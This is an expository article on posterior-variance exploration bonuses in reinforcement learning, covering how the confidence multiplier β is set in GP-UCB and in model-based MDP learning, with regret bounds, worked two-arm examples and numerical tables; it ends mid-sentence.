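# Posterior-variance exploration bonuses in reinforcement learning and the confidence multiplier β

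## What a posterior-variance bonus is and what β does

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. It has to try unfamiliar actions to learn about them, but doing so can mean giving up reward. A posterior-variance exploration bonus is one way to decide how much to explore. The agent keeps a probability distribution over what it does not know, measures how wide that distribution is for each action, and adds a multiple of the width to its estimate of the action's value. The multiple is β, the confidence multiplier. When β is zero, the agent takes the action that looks best so far. As β grows, it increasingly chooses the actions it knows least about.

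Exploration bonuses are popular where rewards are weak or rare. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists how to specify the bonus as one of the main questions in designing such a method. The posterior-variance version uses a short formula, and most of the difficulty is in choosing β, the one number the formula leaves open.

### Exploring, exploiting and planning

The simplest version of the problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines. In each round the agent pulls one arm and sees a noisy reward. It can exploit by pulling the arm with the best record, or explore by pulling one it has rarely tried, in case that arm turns out better. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an online shop that shows each visitor one advertisement and wants to learn which one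 sells.

Usually an action also changes what happens next. An advertisement may put a product in the customer's basket, and the basket affects which advertisement works after that. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of such a problem. It has a set of states s (here, the basket and the customer's mood to go on shopping), a set of actions a, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, an expected reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The value function V(s) gives the total discounted reward that a policy can expect from state s onward, and the Q-function Q(s, a) gives the same total when the agent takes action a first. For the best possible policy, the Q-function satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

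Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. An agent that knew P and R could start from any guess at Q and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error in Q by at most γ. Computing a policy from a known or estimated model in this way is called planning.

A learning agent does not know P or R. A model-based method estimates them from data and then plans with the estimates, while a model-free method learns Q directly. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between data and memory, in which model-based methods can make the best possible use of data and model-free methods avoid storing a full description of the environment. For exploration bonuses, the methods differ in what the agent is uncertain about. A model-based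 agent is uncertain about rewards and transition probabilities and observes samples of both, whereas a model-free agent is uncertain about Q, a long-run total that it never observes directly.

### The posterior and its spread

Bayesian learning starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes how likely the agent considers each possibility before it has any data. Bayes' rule reweights each one by how well it explains the data, and the result is the posterior.

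Take one arm with an unknown mean reward. Let the prior for that mean be normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and let every pull return the true mean plus normal noise of variance 1. For normal distributions the precisions (one over the variance) add up. The prior contributes 1 and each pull contributes 1, so after n pulls the precision is n + 1. The posterior is normal again, with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

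μ = (sum of the n rewards) / (n + 1)

σ = 1/√(n + 1)

So σ starts at 1 and falls to 0.5 after 3 pulls, 0.2 after 24 and 0.1 after 99. Halving σ takes about four times as many pulls. In this model, σ depends only on the number of pulls, not on the rewards they return.

The noise in the arm does not shrink with more pulls. After 24 pulls, the agent's forecast of the next reward has variance 1.04, of which 1 comes from the noise and 0.04 from the agent's uncertainty about the mean. Only the 0.04, which is epistemic uncertainty and shrinks with data, enters the bonus. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2012), in *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point for MDPs, where the posterior variance of the model's parameters tends towards zero with experience, however random the world is. If an action leads left or right with equal probability, experience never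 makes the next outcome predictable, but it does reduce the agent's uncertainty about that probability. An agent that earned a bonus for total variance would keep returning to the noisiest arm even when it had almost nothing left to learn there.

With independent arms, σ is little more than a visit count in another form, and simpler methods that pay a bonus of β/√n for the nth visit behave almost identically. The posterior earns its keep when the prior links one choice to another. A Gaussian process (GP), a prior over whole functions, does this with a kernel k(x, x′) that states how strongly the values at two inputs x and x′ go together. After some observations the variance at x is

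σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k(x)

Here k(x, x) is the prior variance, k(x) lists the covariances between x and the inputs already tried, K holds the covariances among those inputs, I is the identity matrix and s² is the noise variance. The subtracted term is the reduction in variance due to the data, and it is large when x resembles something the agent has tried. For a single arm with n pulls it equals n/(n + 1), which leaves 1/(n + 1) as before. Sorg and colleagues give an extreme case of useful prior knowledge. If the agent knows that every action has a fixed outcome, the variance for an action drops to zero after one trial, whereas a count-based bonus would keep rewarding repeats.

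All of this is accurate only to the extent that the prior and the noise model are. Suppose the noise variance in the single-arm example is 4 but the agent assumes 1. After 24 pulls it computes σ = 0.2, while the correct figure is about 0.38. Nearly doubling β would give that arm the correct bonus. In practice, then, β often compensates for a σ of the wrong size as well as setting how strongly the agent explores.

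### The rule and its notation

The rule itself is to choose the action a with the highest value of

μ(a) + β σ(a)

that is, the posterior mean plus β times the posterior standard deviation. The best-known statement of it comes from Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, who named their algorithm GP-UCB, for Gaussian process upper confidence bound. They arrive at the rule by way of two simpler ones that fail. Choosing the highest μ is "too greedy too soon" and tends to get stuck at a minor peak of the unknown function. Choosing the highest σ is a good way to learn the function everywhere, but it spends samples on regions that plainly do not contain the maximum. With a fixed kernel and noise level, it does not use the observed rewards at all. The sum of the two terms favours inputs that look good or that the agent hardly knows.

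From here on, β means the number that multiplies σ. Srinivas and colleagues write the bonus as √β σ, so their β is the square of this multiplier. Kristiadi (2025), in *Introduction to the Analysis of Probabilistic Decision-Making Algorithms*, writes the same algorithm with βσ and so gives a formula for β². Confusing the two conventions can cause a large error. With two arms, in round 28, and a permitted failure probability of 10%, the formula in Srinivas and colleagues' theorem gives their β as about 20, which is a multiplier of about 4.5. Other papers call the multiplier λ, η or c.

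### Two arms, worked through

Suppose an agent faces two arms under the normal model above. It has pulled arm A 24 times and arm B 3 times. Arm A has posterior mean 0.60 and σ = 0.2, and arm B has posterior mean 0.40 and σ = 0.5.

An agent with β = 0 pulls A, and if A's mean holds up, it never pulls B again, having rejected it after three disappointing pulls. B still has about a 36% probability of being the better arm, because the difference between the two true means has a posterior mean of 0.20 in A's favour and a standard deviation of √(0.04 + 0.25), or about 0.54.

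With a bonus, A scores 0.60 + 0.2β and B scores 0.40 + 0.5β. The scores are equal when 0.3β = 0.2, so the choice switches from A to B at β = 2/3.

Now suppose B keeps returning 0.40 on average, so its posterior mean stays at 0.40 while its σ shrinks. The agent goes back to A once B's score, 0.40 + β/√(n + 1), drops below A's, where n counts all pulls of B. At β = 1, A scores 0.80. B's score falls from 0.90 to 0.85, then 0.81, then 0.78, so the agent returns to A after 3 more pulls of B. At β = 2, A scores 1.00, and the agent returns to it after 8 more pulls of B.

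| β | Score of A | Score of B | First choice | Further pulls of B before returning to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | A | 0 |
| 2/3 | 0.73 | 0.73 | tie | 0 or 1 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | B | 3 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.40 | B | 8 |
| 5 | 1.60 | 2.90 | B | 14 |

The last column levels off because, however large β is, the agent returns to A after at most 21 further pulls. By then it has tried each arm 24 times and their bonuses are equal, so an agent with a very large β in effect pulls the arms in turn.

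After the agent returns to A at β = 1, seven more pulls shrink A's bonus enough that B has the higher score again, so the agent goes back to B. Its pulls of B become rarer and eventually stop, because A's score never falls below 0.60 and B's score falls to 0.60 when n + 1 = 25β². If the posterior means stay the same, B gets 24 pulls in total at β = 1 and 99 at β = 2, so doubling β roughly quadruples the time the agent spends on the arm that looks worse.

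### Optimism, regret and sample complexity

Whether those extra pulls were wasted depends on B's true mean. If it is 0.40 and A's is 0.60, each pull of B loses 0.20 of expected reward. The total loss is 4.8 at β = 1 and 19.8 at β = 2, and then it stops growing. If B's true mean is 0.80 instead, the agent with β = 0 loses 0.20 of expected reward on every pull of A indefinitely.

Regret is the running total of such losses, or the reward that the best policy would have collected in expectation minus what the agent's choices collect. An algorithm has "no regret" when its average regret per round tends to zero. Abandoning a good arm is the standard way to fail that test. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regret. Frequentist regret is measured in a fixed world, and a guarantee has to hold in that world. Bayesian regret is an average over worlds drawn from the prior, so a rare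 world in which the algorithm does badly counts only in proportion to its probability.

Here, sample complexity is the number of time steps on which the agent acts noticeably worse than the best policy. A bound on it limits how many of these steps occur, but not when they occur. Chen and colleagues use the term for a related quantity, the number of samples needed before the error falls below a set threshold with high probability. They show how to turn a regret bound into a guarantee of that kind.

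Most proofs of either sort of bound rely on optimism, meaning the agent acts on value estimates that are, with high probability, at least as high as the true optimal values. It therefore cannot overlook a good option for long. If the estimate for the option it chooses is right, it collects the reward, and if the estimate is too high, the visit produces data that lowers both σ and the estimate. Under the normal posterior in the example, each arm's score exceeds its true mean with probability 84% when β = 1 and just under 98% when β = 2. Chen and colleagues trace the principle to a 1985 paper by Lai and Robbins and remark that the right size of the bonus relative to the reward estimate is in general "far from obvious".

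### Planning with an uncertain model

In an MDP the agent must also travel to the places it is uncertain about, so the bonus has to affect plans as well as single choices. The natural starting point for a Bayesian agent is the mean MDP. The agent averages all the models it considers possible, weighted by its current posterior b, to get a mean reward R_b and mean transition probabilities P_b. It then plans as though that average were the truth, and holds b fixed while it plans:

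Q(s, a) = R_b(s, a) + γ Σ P_b(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

The agent updates b after each real step and then replans, but within each plan it never expects to learn anything. In the two-arm example, the mean-MDP agent pulls A because it counts no benefit from pulling B beyond the 0.40. Chen and colleagues describe the same defect, saying that agents that plan with a plain statistical estimate of the model may neglect parts of the environment that are poorly understood and highly rewarding.

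The Bayes-optimal policy repairs this at the root. It maximises expected reward under the prior and counts the future benefit of what the agent will learn. Its equation differs from the one above only in that the posterior becomes part of the state and changes along with it:

Q(⟨s, b⟩, a) = R_b(s, a) + γ Σ P_b(s′ | s, a) max Q(⟨s′, b′⟩, a′)

where b′ is the posterior after the agent has seen the move from s to s′ and the reward that came with it. An agent that solves this equation needs no bonus and no β, because the worth of information is already in the sum.

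One more pull of B would cut its posterior variance from 1/4 to 1/5 and shift its posterior mean up or down, with a standard deviation of √0.05, or about 0.22. The mean would usually stay below 0.60, and the agent would return to A having gained nothing, but sometimes it would rise above 0.60 and the agent would switch. Averaged over both cases, the option to switch is worth about 0.023 on each later pull, while the trial gives up 0.20 in expected reward. Trying B once and then committing to whichever arm has the higher mean therefore raises expected total reward if at least nine pulls remain after the trial. With only one pull left, the Bayes-optimal choice is A. The amount of exploration worth doing depends on how long the agent can use what it learns, which σ does not measure, so β has to account for it if a bonus is to imitate the Bayes-optimal policy.

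Solving the exact equation is infeasible for nearly all problems. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues calculate that if every state can lead to every other, a planner has to consider |S|ᵗ combinations of state and posterior after t steps, where |S| is the number of states. With ten states and ten steps, that is already ten billion. The planner can't save much work by reusing results either, since, as Sorg and colleagues point out, an agent that keeps learning may rarely or never return to the same posterior. A famous exception is bandits with independent arms and discounted reward, for which Gittins proved in 1979 that the agent can compute an index for each arm separately and pull the arm with the highest one. Even there, the calculation is laborious enough that later work has mostly used simpler rules.

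Sorg and colleagues therefore keep the cheap mean MDP and add a bonus to its reward, to help make up for the learning that the plan leaves out:

R_b(s, a) + β_R σ_R(s, a) + β_P √(Σ σ_P²(s′ | s, a))

Here σ_R is the posterior standard deviation of the expected reward, σ_P² is the posterior variance of each transition probability, and each kind of uncertainty has its own multiplier. Because the bonus is part of the reward, the Bellman equation carries it back to earlier states. With γ = 0.9, a bonus of 1 on an untried door three moves away adds about 0.73 to the value of heading towards it now. Adding the bonus hardly changes the amount of computation needed for planning.

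### Four views of β and three open questions

Researchers interpret the multiplier β in different ways. Some treat it as the width of a confidence interval, which should be just large enough for μ + βσ to exceed the true value with a stated probability. Srinivas and colleagues set β this way. Others treat it as a stand-in for the value of learning, which brings a short-sighted planner closer to the Bayes-optimal policy. Sorg and colleagues motivate their bonus this way, although their proof relies on optimism. Many practitioners treat β as a setting to tune. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which uses a bonus based on generalised visit counts, calls it a knob that makes the agent explore too much if set too high and stay greedy if set too low. Other researchers prefer methods without the multiplier, such as posterior sampling, in which the agent draws one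 model from its posterior and acts as if that model were true. *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (2016) states this preference in its title.

These views differ on three questions. The first is how uncertainty accumulates over many steps, since uncertainty about a long-run value combines uncertainty about every reward and transition that contributes to it. The second is how large β must be, because the values the proofs require can be far larger than those that perform well in experiments. The third is whether a bonus should reward posterior variance at all, since an agent can be very uncertain about something that doesn't affect what it should do.

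## β as the width of a confidence interval: the bandit case

If β sets the width of a confidence interval, it should be possible to calculate it. The calculation is simplest for GP-UCB, because the problem has no states and requires no planning. In each round t, the agent picks an input x_t from a finite set X and observes f(x_t) plus normal noise of variance s². Srinivas and colleagues assume that the unknown function f is drawn from the same GP prior that the agent uses, that the prior variance is at most 1 at every input, and that the agent knows the kernel and the noise level. Under these assumptions the posterior is exactly right, and the agent only has to decide how many standard deviations the interval should extend from the posterior mean. The algorithm is still standard teaching. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization*, a tutorial for laboratory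 scientists by Yu, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), includes a section on GP-UCB and its guarantees.

*Parallelizing Exploration–Exploitation Tradeoffs with Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Desautels, Krause and Burdick, 2012) identifies three parts of the proof. First, the intervals μ ± βσ contain the true values with high probability. Second, the width of the interval at the chosen input limits the regret of that round. Third, the widths shrink quickly enough. The formula for β comes from the first part.

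### Where the formula for β comes from

Take one input x in one round. Given the data so far, f(x) is normal with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). This is true however the agent chose its earlier inputs, because the posterior already conditions on those choices. The probability that f(x) lies more than β standard deviations from μ(x) is at most

e^(−β²/2)

This follows from comparing the standard normal density at c + u with the density at u, where c and u are positive. The ratio is e^(−c²/2) · e^(−cu), which is at most e^(−c²/2) because the second factor is at most 1. Integrating over u shows that the tail beyond c has probability at most ½e^(−c²/2), so the two tails together have probability at most e^(−c²/2).

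The proof needs valid intervals at every input, because the best input is not known in advance. By the union bound, the probability that at least one interval fails is at most the sum of their separate failure probabilities. With |X| inputs, the probability of a failure in a given round is therefore at most |X| e^(−β²/2).

The intervals must also hold in every round, and the rounds have no fixed end, so the permitted failure probability δ cannot be split evenly. Srinivas and colleagues allot 6δ/(π²t²) to round t. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, these shares add up to δ. Setting |X| e^(−β²/2) equal to the share of round t and solving for β gives

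β_t² = 2 log(|X| t² π² / 6δ)

With 1,000 inputs, in round 100 and with δ = 0.05, β² is 39.2 and β is about 6.3. Of the 39.2, the round number accounts for 18.4, the number of inputs for 13.8, and δ with the constants for the remaining 7.0. Because of the logarithm, much harder problems need only a slightly larger β:

| Inputs | Round | δ | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.05 | 6.3 |
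| 1,000 | 100 | 0.0005 | 7.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.05 | 7.3 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.05 | 7.6 |

Still, 6.3 standard deviations is a large margin, since a single normal variable exceeds its mean by that much only about twice in ten billion draws. The tail inequality adds little of the excess, as exact normal probabilities would only lower β to 5.9. The union bound is looser because it counts errors at neighbouring inputs and in successive rounds as separate chances to fail, although for a smooth function these errors nearly coincide.

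A weaker guarantee also permits a smaller β. In *Bayesian Analysis of Combinatorial Gaussian Process Bandits*, Sandberg, Åkerblom and Haghir Chehreghani (2023) bound only the Bayesian regret, which is the regret averaged over the prior. Their formula for β does not include δ, and it gives a multiplier of 5.5 for 1,000 inputs in round 100.

When the inputs form a continuous region, there are infinitely many intervals and the sum diverges. Srinivas and colleagues avoid this by using a grid that becomes finer as t grows. The grid appears only in the proof. The number of grid points rises exponentially with the dimension d of the region, so β² gains a term roughly proportional to d. The argument also needs f to be smooth enough that it cannot change sharply between grid points. This holds for the squared exponential kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2ℓ²), whose functions are very smooth and vary over a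 distance of about ℓ. It also holds for Matérn kernels with ν > 2, where ν is a parameter that gives smoother functions as it increases.

### From interval width to regret

Suppose all the intervals are valid, and let x* be the best input. Then

f(x*) ≤ μ(x*) + βσ(x*) ≤ μ(x_t) + βσ(x_t) ≤ f(x_t) + 2βσ(x_t)

The first inequality follows from the upper end of the interval at x*. The second holds because the agent picked x_t for having the highest score. The third follows from the lower end of the interval at x_t, since the estimate there is too high by at most βσ(x_t). So the regret in round t, f(x*) − f(x_t), is at most 2βσ(x_t). The agent can calculate this bound without knowing x* or f(x*).

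This is also the best argument for taking the interval view seriously. If β is too small, the first inequality fails and the agent may abandon x*. The regret bound grows in proportion to β, which is a reason not to make β larger than validity requires.

What remains is to show that σ(x_t) cannot stay large for long. Here Srinivas and colleagues bring in information gain, the amount by which observations reduce uncertainty about f, measured as a fall in entropy. An observation at an input with posterior variance σ² yields ½ log(1 + σ²/s²), so it reveals much when σ² is large compared with the noise and almost nothing when σ² is small. The total for the T inputs that the agent chose is

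I_T = ½ Σ log(1 + σ²(x_t)/s²)

where each σ² is the variance just before the observation. The maximum information gain γ_T is the largest total that any T inputs could yield. It depends on the kernel, the noise and the set of inputs, but not on f.

For a variance between 0 and 1, σ² is at most log(1 + σ²/s²) / log(1 + 1/s²), because the right-hand side is a concave curve that meets σ² at both ends. Adding this up over the rounds gives

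Σ σ²(x_t) ≤ 2γ_T / log(1 + 1/s²)

For example, if a single arm has prior and noise variance 1 and is pulled 24 times, the variances before each pull are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/24, which add up to 3.8. The information gain is ½ log 25, or 1.6, so the inequality bounds this sum by 4.6.

Squaring the per-round regret and summing therefore gives at most 4β_T² · 2γ_T / log(1 + 1/s²), since β only increases. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of a sum of T numbers is at most T times the sum of their squares. With C = 8/log(1 + 1/s²), the result is

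R_T ≤ √(C T β_T² γ_T)

for every T at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. The average regret per round goes to zero whenever β_T² γ_T grows more slowly than T.

Smoothness keeps γ_T small. If the function's values at different inputs were unrelated, the agent would learn the same amount from each new input, γ_T would grow in proportion to T until the agent had tried them all, and the bound would be useless until then. For linear functions of d variables, γ_T grows like d log T, and for the squared exponential kernel it grows like (log T)^(d+1). For Matérn kernels, Sandberg and colleagues quote T^(d/(2ν+d)) up to logarithmic factors, a later and tighter bound than the original. γ_T can be estimated numerically before the first experiment, because repeatedly picking the input with the highest variance collects at least 63% of the maximum information, and the variances do not depend on the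 rewards.

The interval view can also determine how β should change when the problem changes. Desautels and colleagues consider agents that must choose a whole batch of inputs before seeing any results. To keep the batch from clustering around one input, their algorithm shrinks σ as though the pending results had arrived, but this makes the intervals too narrow. They prove that σ shrinks by at most a factor of e^I, where I is the information that the pending observations will yield, so multiplying β by e^I makes the intervals valid again. For an arm with 3 past pulls and 5 pending ones, σ falls from 1/2 to 1/3, a factor of 1.5, which equals e^I.

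### How much the bound promises

The bound describes how fast regret grows, but it is a poor forecast of actual losses. For two independent arms with prior and noise variance 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound on regret after 1,000 rounds is about 1,600, or 1.6 per round. Choosing between the arms by tossing a coin would lose 0.56 per round on average. After 100,000 rounds the bound has fallen to 0.26 per round, which is low enough to rule out performance as bad as coin tossing. The experiments that Yu and colleagues have in mind can each take days to weeks and cost hundreds to thousands of dollars, so running 100,000 of them would be impractical.

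Actual losses are much smaller than the theorem's bound. Suppose arms A and B have true means of 0.60 and 0.40, and the posterior means stay at those values. By round 100,000, the theorem's β has risen to 7.4 and the agent has pulled B about 1,100 times, losing about 220 in total, compared with a bound of about 26,000.

In this example the agent never stops pulling B, because β keeps rising and eventually outweighs any gap between the arms. By round one million it has pulled B nearly 1,500 times. Cai, Gomes and Scarlett (2021) observe in *Lenient Regret and Good-Action Identification in Gaussian Process Bandits* that β grows without limit in every known version of GP-UCB that has a guarantee, so the agent keeps returning to regions it has good reason to think inferior. A constant β would avoid this, but the union bound over endless rounds rules it out.

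Cai and colleagues also show that much of the worst-case regret comes from choices that are nearly optimal. They count only the choices whose value is more than Δ below the best. Each of these has posterior variance above Δ²/(4β²), and the sum of the variances is bounded, so the number N of such choices satisfies N ≤ C β_T² γ_N / Δ². For the squared exponential kernel, this bound grows like a power of log T, whereas the ordinary regret bound grows at least like √T.

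### A fixed function instead of a random one

In the Bayesian guarantee, the failure probability δ is taken over both the noise and the draw of f from the prior, so the particular function someone wants to optimise could be one for which the intervals fail. The frequentist guarantee treats f as fixed and only the noise as random. It still requires a limit on how irregular f can be, given by a bound on f's norm in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS).

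The reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) contains weighted sums of kernel bumps, Σ_i α_i k(x_i, x), and their limits. Such a sum has squared norm Σ_{i,j} α_i α_j k(x_i, x_j). With k(x, x) = 1, one bump of height 2 has norm 2, and tall or wiggly functions have larger norms. For two independent arms, the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared means, so true means of 0.60 and 0.80 give a norm of 1. The frequentist guarantee covers every function whose norm is at most B.

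The agent runs the same algorithm as before, although nobody drew f from the prior. Cai and colleagues call the posterior "fictitious" in this setting, and take their multiplier from a 2013 result by Abbasi-Yadkori. When the noise variance in the posterior formula is the true one, it is

β_t = B + √(2(γ_{t−1} + log(1/δ)))

The B term accounts for bias: the posterior mean is pulled towards the prior mean of zero, which shifts the estimate by at most Bσ(x) for a function of norm B. The square root accounts for noise. In the Bayesian case, each f(x) has its own normal distribution, so the proof can handle the inputs one at a time. A fixed f has no such distribution, so the proof instead bounds the distance between the whole functions μ and f, in a norm adjusted for the data, and multiplies it by σ(x) to bound the error at each x. This distance includes the noise in every independent direction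 that the data have explored. Just as a random vector with d independent components of size 1 has length about √d, the distance grows like √γ, where γ roughly counts the directions.

The frequentist β is therefore larger for a rich class of functions, since √γ grows faster than the √log t in the Bayesian formula, but it can be smaller for a small problem. For the two arms of norm 1, in round 100 with δ = 0.05, the frequentist formula gives 4.7 and the Bayesian formula gives 5.2. The frequentist proof handles all rounds together, which avoids the t² that the union bound introduces.

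Srinivas and colleagues' original frequentist formula was far more conservative. It sets β_t² = 2B² + 300 γ_t log³(t/δ), where B is an upper bound on the norm. They derived it from a general inequality for sums of noise terms that may depend on the past, and did not try to optimise the constants. The two formulas compare as follows for B = 1, t = 100 and δ = 0.05.

| γ | β, Srinivas and colleagues | β, Cai and colleagues |
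|---|---|---|
| 5 | 812 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 1,623 | 7.8 |
| 100 | 3,630 | 15.4 |

With a multiplier of 812, the posterior mean would barely affect the agent's choices for a very long time. The 2009 theorem established that GP-UCB has no regret for many fixed functions, but it is no guide to setting β. In *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017) narrowed the interval considerably, and they report a regret bound of a better order and markedly better numerical performance.

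With the larger β, the guarantee holds separately for each function f of norm at most B, however improbable f is under the prior. In Srinivas and colleagues' version, the noise need not be normal either, as long as it is bounded and has mean zero given the past. The drawbacks are a wider interval and the need to know B. If B is unknown, Srinivas and colleagues suggest guessing a value and doubling it as needed.

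A guarantee for every function of bounded norm does not include the Bayesian guarantee. A function drawn from a GP with a kernel like the squared exponential has infinite norm with probability 1, because draws are rougher than any function in the RKHS. On a finite set the norm is finite but large. The squared norm of a draw averages |X| when no input is redundant, so with 1,000 inputs the norm bound B would have to be about 32. An agent whose prior is right would then use a β more than five times the 6.3 it needs.

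The wider interval also weakens the regret bound. Since β² is now of order γ_T, the bound becomes γ_T √T. Regret grows at most linearly in T, so this bound is informative only if γ_T grows more slowly than √T, which for Matérn kernels requires d < 2ν. For ν = 5/2 and d = 6, γ_T grows like T^(6/11), so the Bayesian bound is of order T^0.77, while the frequentist bound is of order T^1.05 and therefore uninformative.

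### What the 2025 analysis tightened

Iwazaki (2025) notes in *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* that nobody had improved the understanding of GP-UCB in the Bayesian setting since the original paper. In the frequentist setting, Chowdhury and Gopalan had made progress, followed by Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas (2023), whose sharper inequality gives sublinear regret in cases like the six-dimensional one above.

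Iwazaki leaves the algorithm and its β_t unchanged and examines the step that replaces I_T, the information the agent actually gathers, with γ_T, the most it could gather. This step loses little if the agent spreads its choices over the whole region, but GP-UCB does not do that for long. If all T choices fell on x*, the information gain would be only ½ log(1 + T/s²). In Iwazaki's one-dimensional simulation of 200 rounds, GP-UCB's choices clustered around the maximum, and from about round 30 its information gain grew much as it would if every choice fell on x*.

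Iwazaki turns the observation into a proof using properties of functions drawn from smooth GPs. With high probability, such a function has a single highest peak, every other local peak is lower by some margin, and the function falls off at least quadratically near the top. The argument of Cai and colleagues shows that few rounds have regret above a small threshold. In the remaining rounds, the chosen points lie on the main peak, where low regret means being close to x*. The old bound shows that the average regret falls, so most later choices lie in a shrinking ball around x*, where further observations add little information.

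For the squared exponential kernel, the regret bound is then of order √(T ln² T), down from √(T ln^(d+2) T). Ignoring constants, the new bound at a million rounds is smaller by a factor of √(ln T), about 3.7, in one dimension and ln² T, about 190, in four. For Matérn kernels, the new bound is √T up to logarithms if 2ν + d ≤ ν². The popular choice ν = 5/2 meets this condition in one dimension but not in two, where the improvement is only partial. Scarlett proved in 2018 that expected regret of at least order √T is unavoidable in one dimension, and Iwazaki conjectures that the new bounds are close to the best possible.

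The constants matter, though, because they now depend on the margin between the peaks and the curvature at the maximum, and possibly on the dimension. Iwazaki claims an improvement only in how regret grows with T. The result doesn't bound expected regret, since nobody knows how fast the constants worsen as the required confidence increases. It also doesn't improve the worst case for a fixed function, because that case is a nearly flat function with a small bump, where nothing makes the agent concentrate on the maximum early.

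This result supports the 2009 multiplier, which has a much better guarantee than anyone had proved before. But one of the two logarithms remaining in √(T ln² T) comes from β_T². Scarlett's earlier algorithm achieves √(T ln T), although it has to know the constants of the function in advance.

### The β of the original experiments

Srinivas and colleagues tested GP-UCB on random functions from a squared exponential kernel with ℓ = 0.2, on 1,000 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. They ran 1,000 rounds with δ = 0.1 and averaged over 30 functions. The theorem's β gave competitive results, but cross-validation showed that the algorithm did better when they divided β² by 5, which divides the multiplier β by √5, or about 2.2.

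They also used temperature readings from 46 sensors in an office building and traffic speeds from 357 sensors along a Californian highway. The 2009 paper mentions the factor of 5 only for the random functions. The journal version, Srinivas, Krause and colleagues (2012), in *Information-Theoretic Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, makes the remark after describing all three experiments. If it applies to all of them, the multipliers were these:

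| Experiment | Inputs | Round | Theorem's β | β after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random functions | 1,000 | 1 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| Random functions | 1,000 | 100 | 6.2 | 2.8 |
| Random functions | 1,000 | 1,000 | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| Temperature | 46 | 46 | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| Traffic | 357 | 357 | 6.4 | 2.9 |

At β = 2.8 the proof no longer applies. For round 100, the union bound on the probability that at least one of the 1,000 inputs has an interval that misses its true value is 23, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Using exact normal tail probabilities, about 6 of the 1,000 intervals would miss on average.

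This does no harm partly because the risks at the 1,000 points overlap. With ℓ = 0.2, neighbouring points have a correlation above 0.9999. But counting only ten distinct inputs would still leave β at 5.3, so this overlap cannot explain the whole gap. The risks in successive rounds overlap too. Most failures are also harmless, because an interval that misses at a mediocre input rarely changes what the agent does, and the experiments measured average regret, on which an occasional bad run has little effect. The theorem's β is large enough to prevent all of these failures in 90% of runs.

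The comparison with other methods supports the GP-UCB rule more than it supports any particular β. On the temperature data, GP-UCB did as well as expected improvement, which picks the input with the largest average gain over the best value so far, and both clearly beat the other methods. On the random functions and the traffic data, maximising the probability of any improvement worked as well as these two. Expected improvement has no confidence multiplier, and in 2012 Srinivas and colleagues still listed whether it could achieve sublinear regret as an open question.

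## β as the width of a confidence interval: model-based learning

In a bandit, the agent has confidence intervals around the quantity it wants to maximise. An agent that learns a model of an MDP instead has intervals around rewards and transition probabilities, but it chooses actions by their long-run value. An error in one transition probability can affect every later reward, so β must account for the effect of such errors on long-run value if the agent's plans are to be optimistic.

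### From Chebyshev's inequality to optimism

Sorg and colleagues wanted a bonus that works with any prior, including priors under which a discovery in one place changes the agent's beliefs about another. The posterior need not be normal in that case, so they could not use the normal tail bound behind GP-UCB. They used Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any quantity X with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

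P(|X − μ| ≥ η) ≤ σ²/η²

Setting the right-hand side equal to the permitted failure probability ρ gives η = σ/√ρ, so the interval extends 1/√ρ standard deviations from the mean.

For the expected reward of an action, the error is then at most σ_R/√ρ. For the transition probabilities, the failure probabilities of the separate next states add up, so with probability at least 1 − ρ every one of them lies within

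η_P = √(Σ σ_P²(s′ | s, a)) / √ρ

of its posterior mean. The square root of summed variances in the bonus comes from this step.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no state can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ). If the mean model puts each of the S transition probabilities too low by η_P, the plan undervalues the future by at most γSη_P/(1 − γ). The bonus has to cover this and the reward error together:

(1/√ρ) · [σ_R(s, a) + (γS/(1 − γ)) √(Σ σ_P²(s′ | s, a))]

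β_R is 1/√ρ, and β_P is larger by a factor of γS/(1 − γ). With this bonus, applying the Bellman equation once in the mean MDP gives a value at least as high as in the true MDP. Repeating the step preserves the inequality, so the whole value function is optimistic.

What remains is to count the ways this can fail. There is one interval for the reward and one for the transitions of each of the SA state–action pairs. The algorithm in the proof replans only when the agent has tried some pair often enough for it to count as known, which happens at most SA times. By the union bound, the probability of any failure is at most 2S²A²ρ. As in the Bayesian guarantee for GP-UCB, this probability refers to worlds drawn from the agent's own prior. Setting it equal to δ gives

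β_P = γ S² A √(2/δ) / (1 − γ)

Take 5 states, 2 actions and δ = 0.05, with a discount of 0.95 chosen for illustration. Then ρ is 0.00025, 1/√ρ is 63 and γS/(1 − γ) is 95, so β_P is about 6,000. Small changes to the problem move it a long way:

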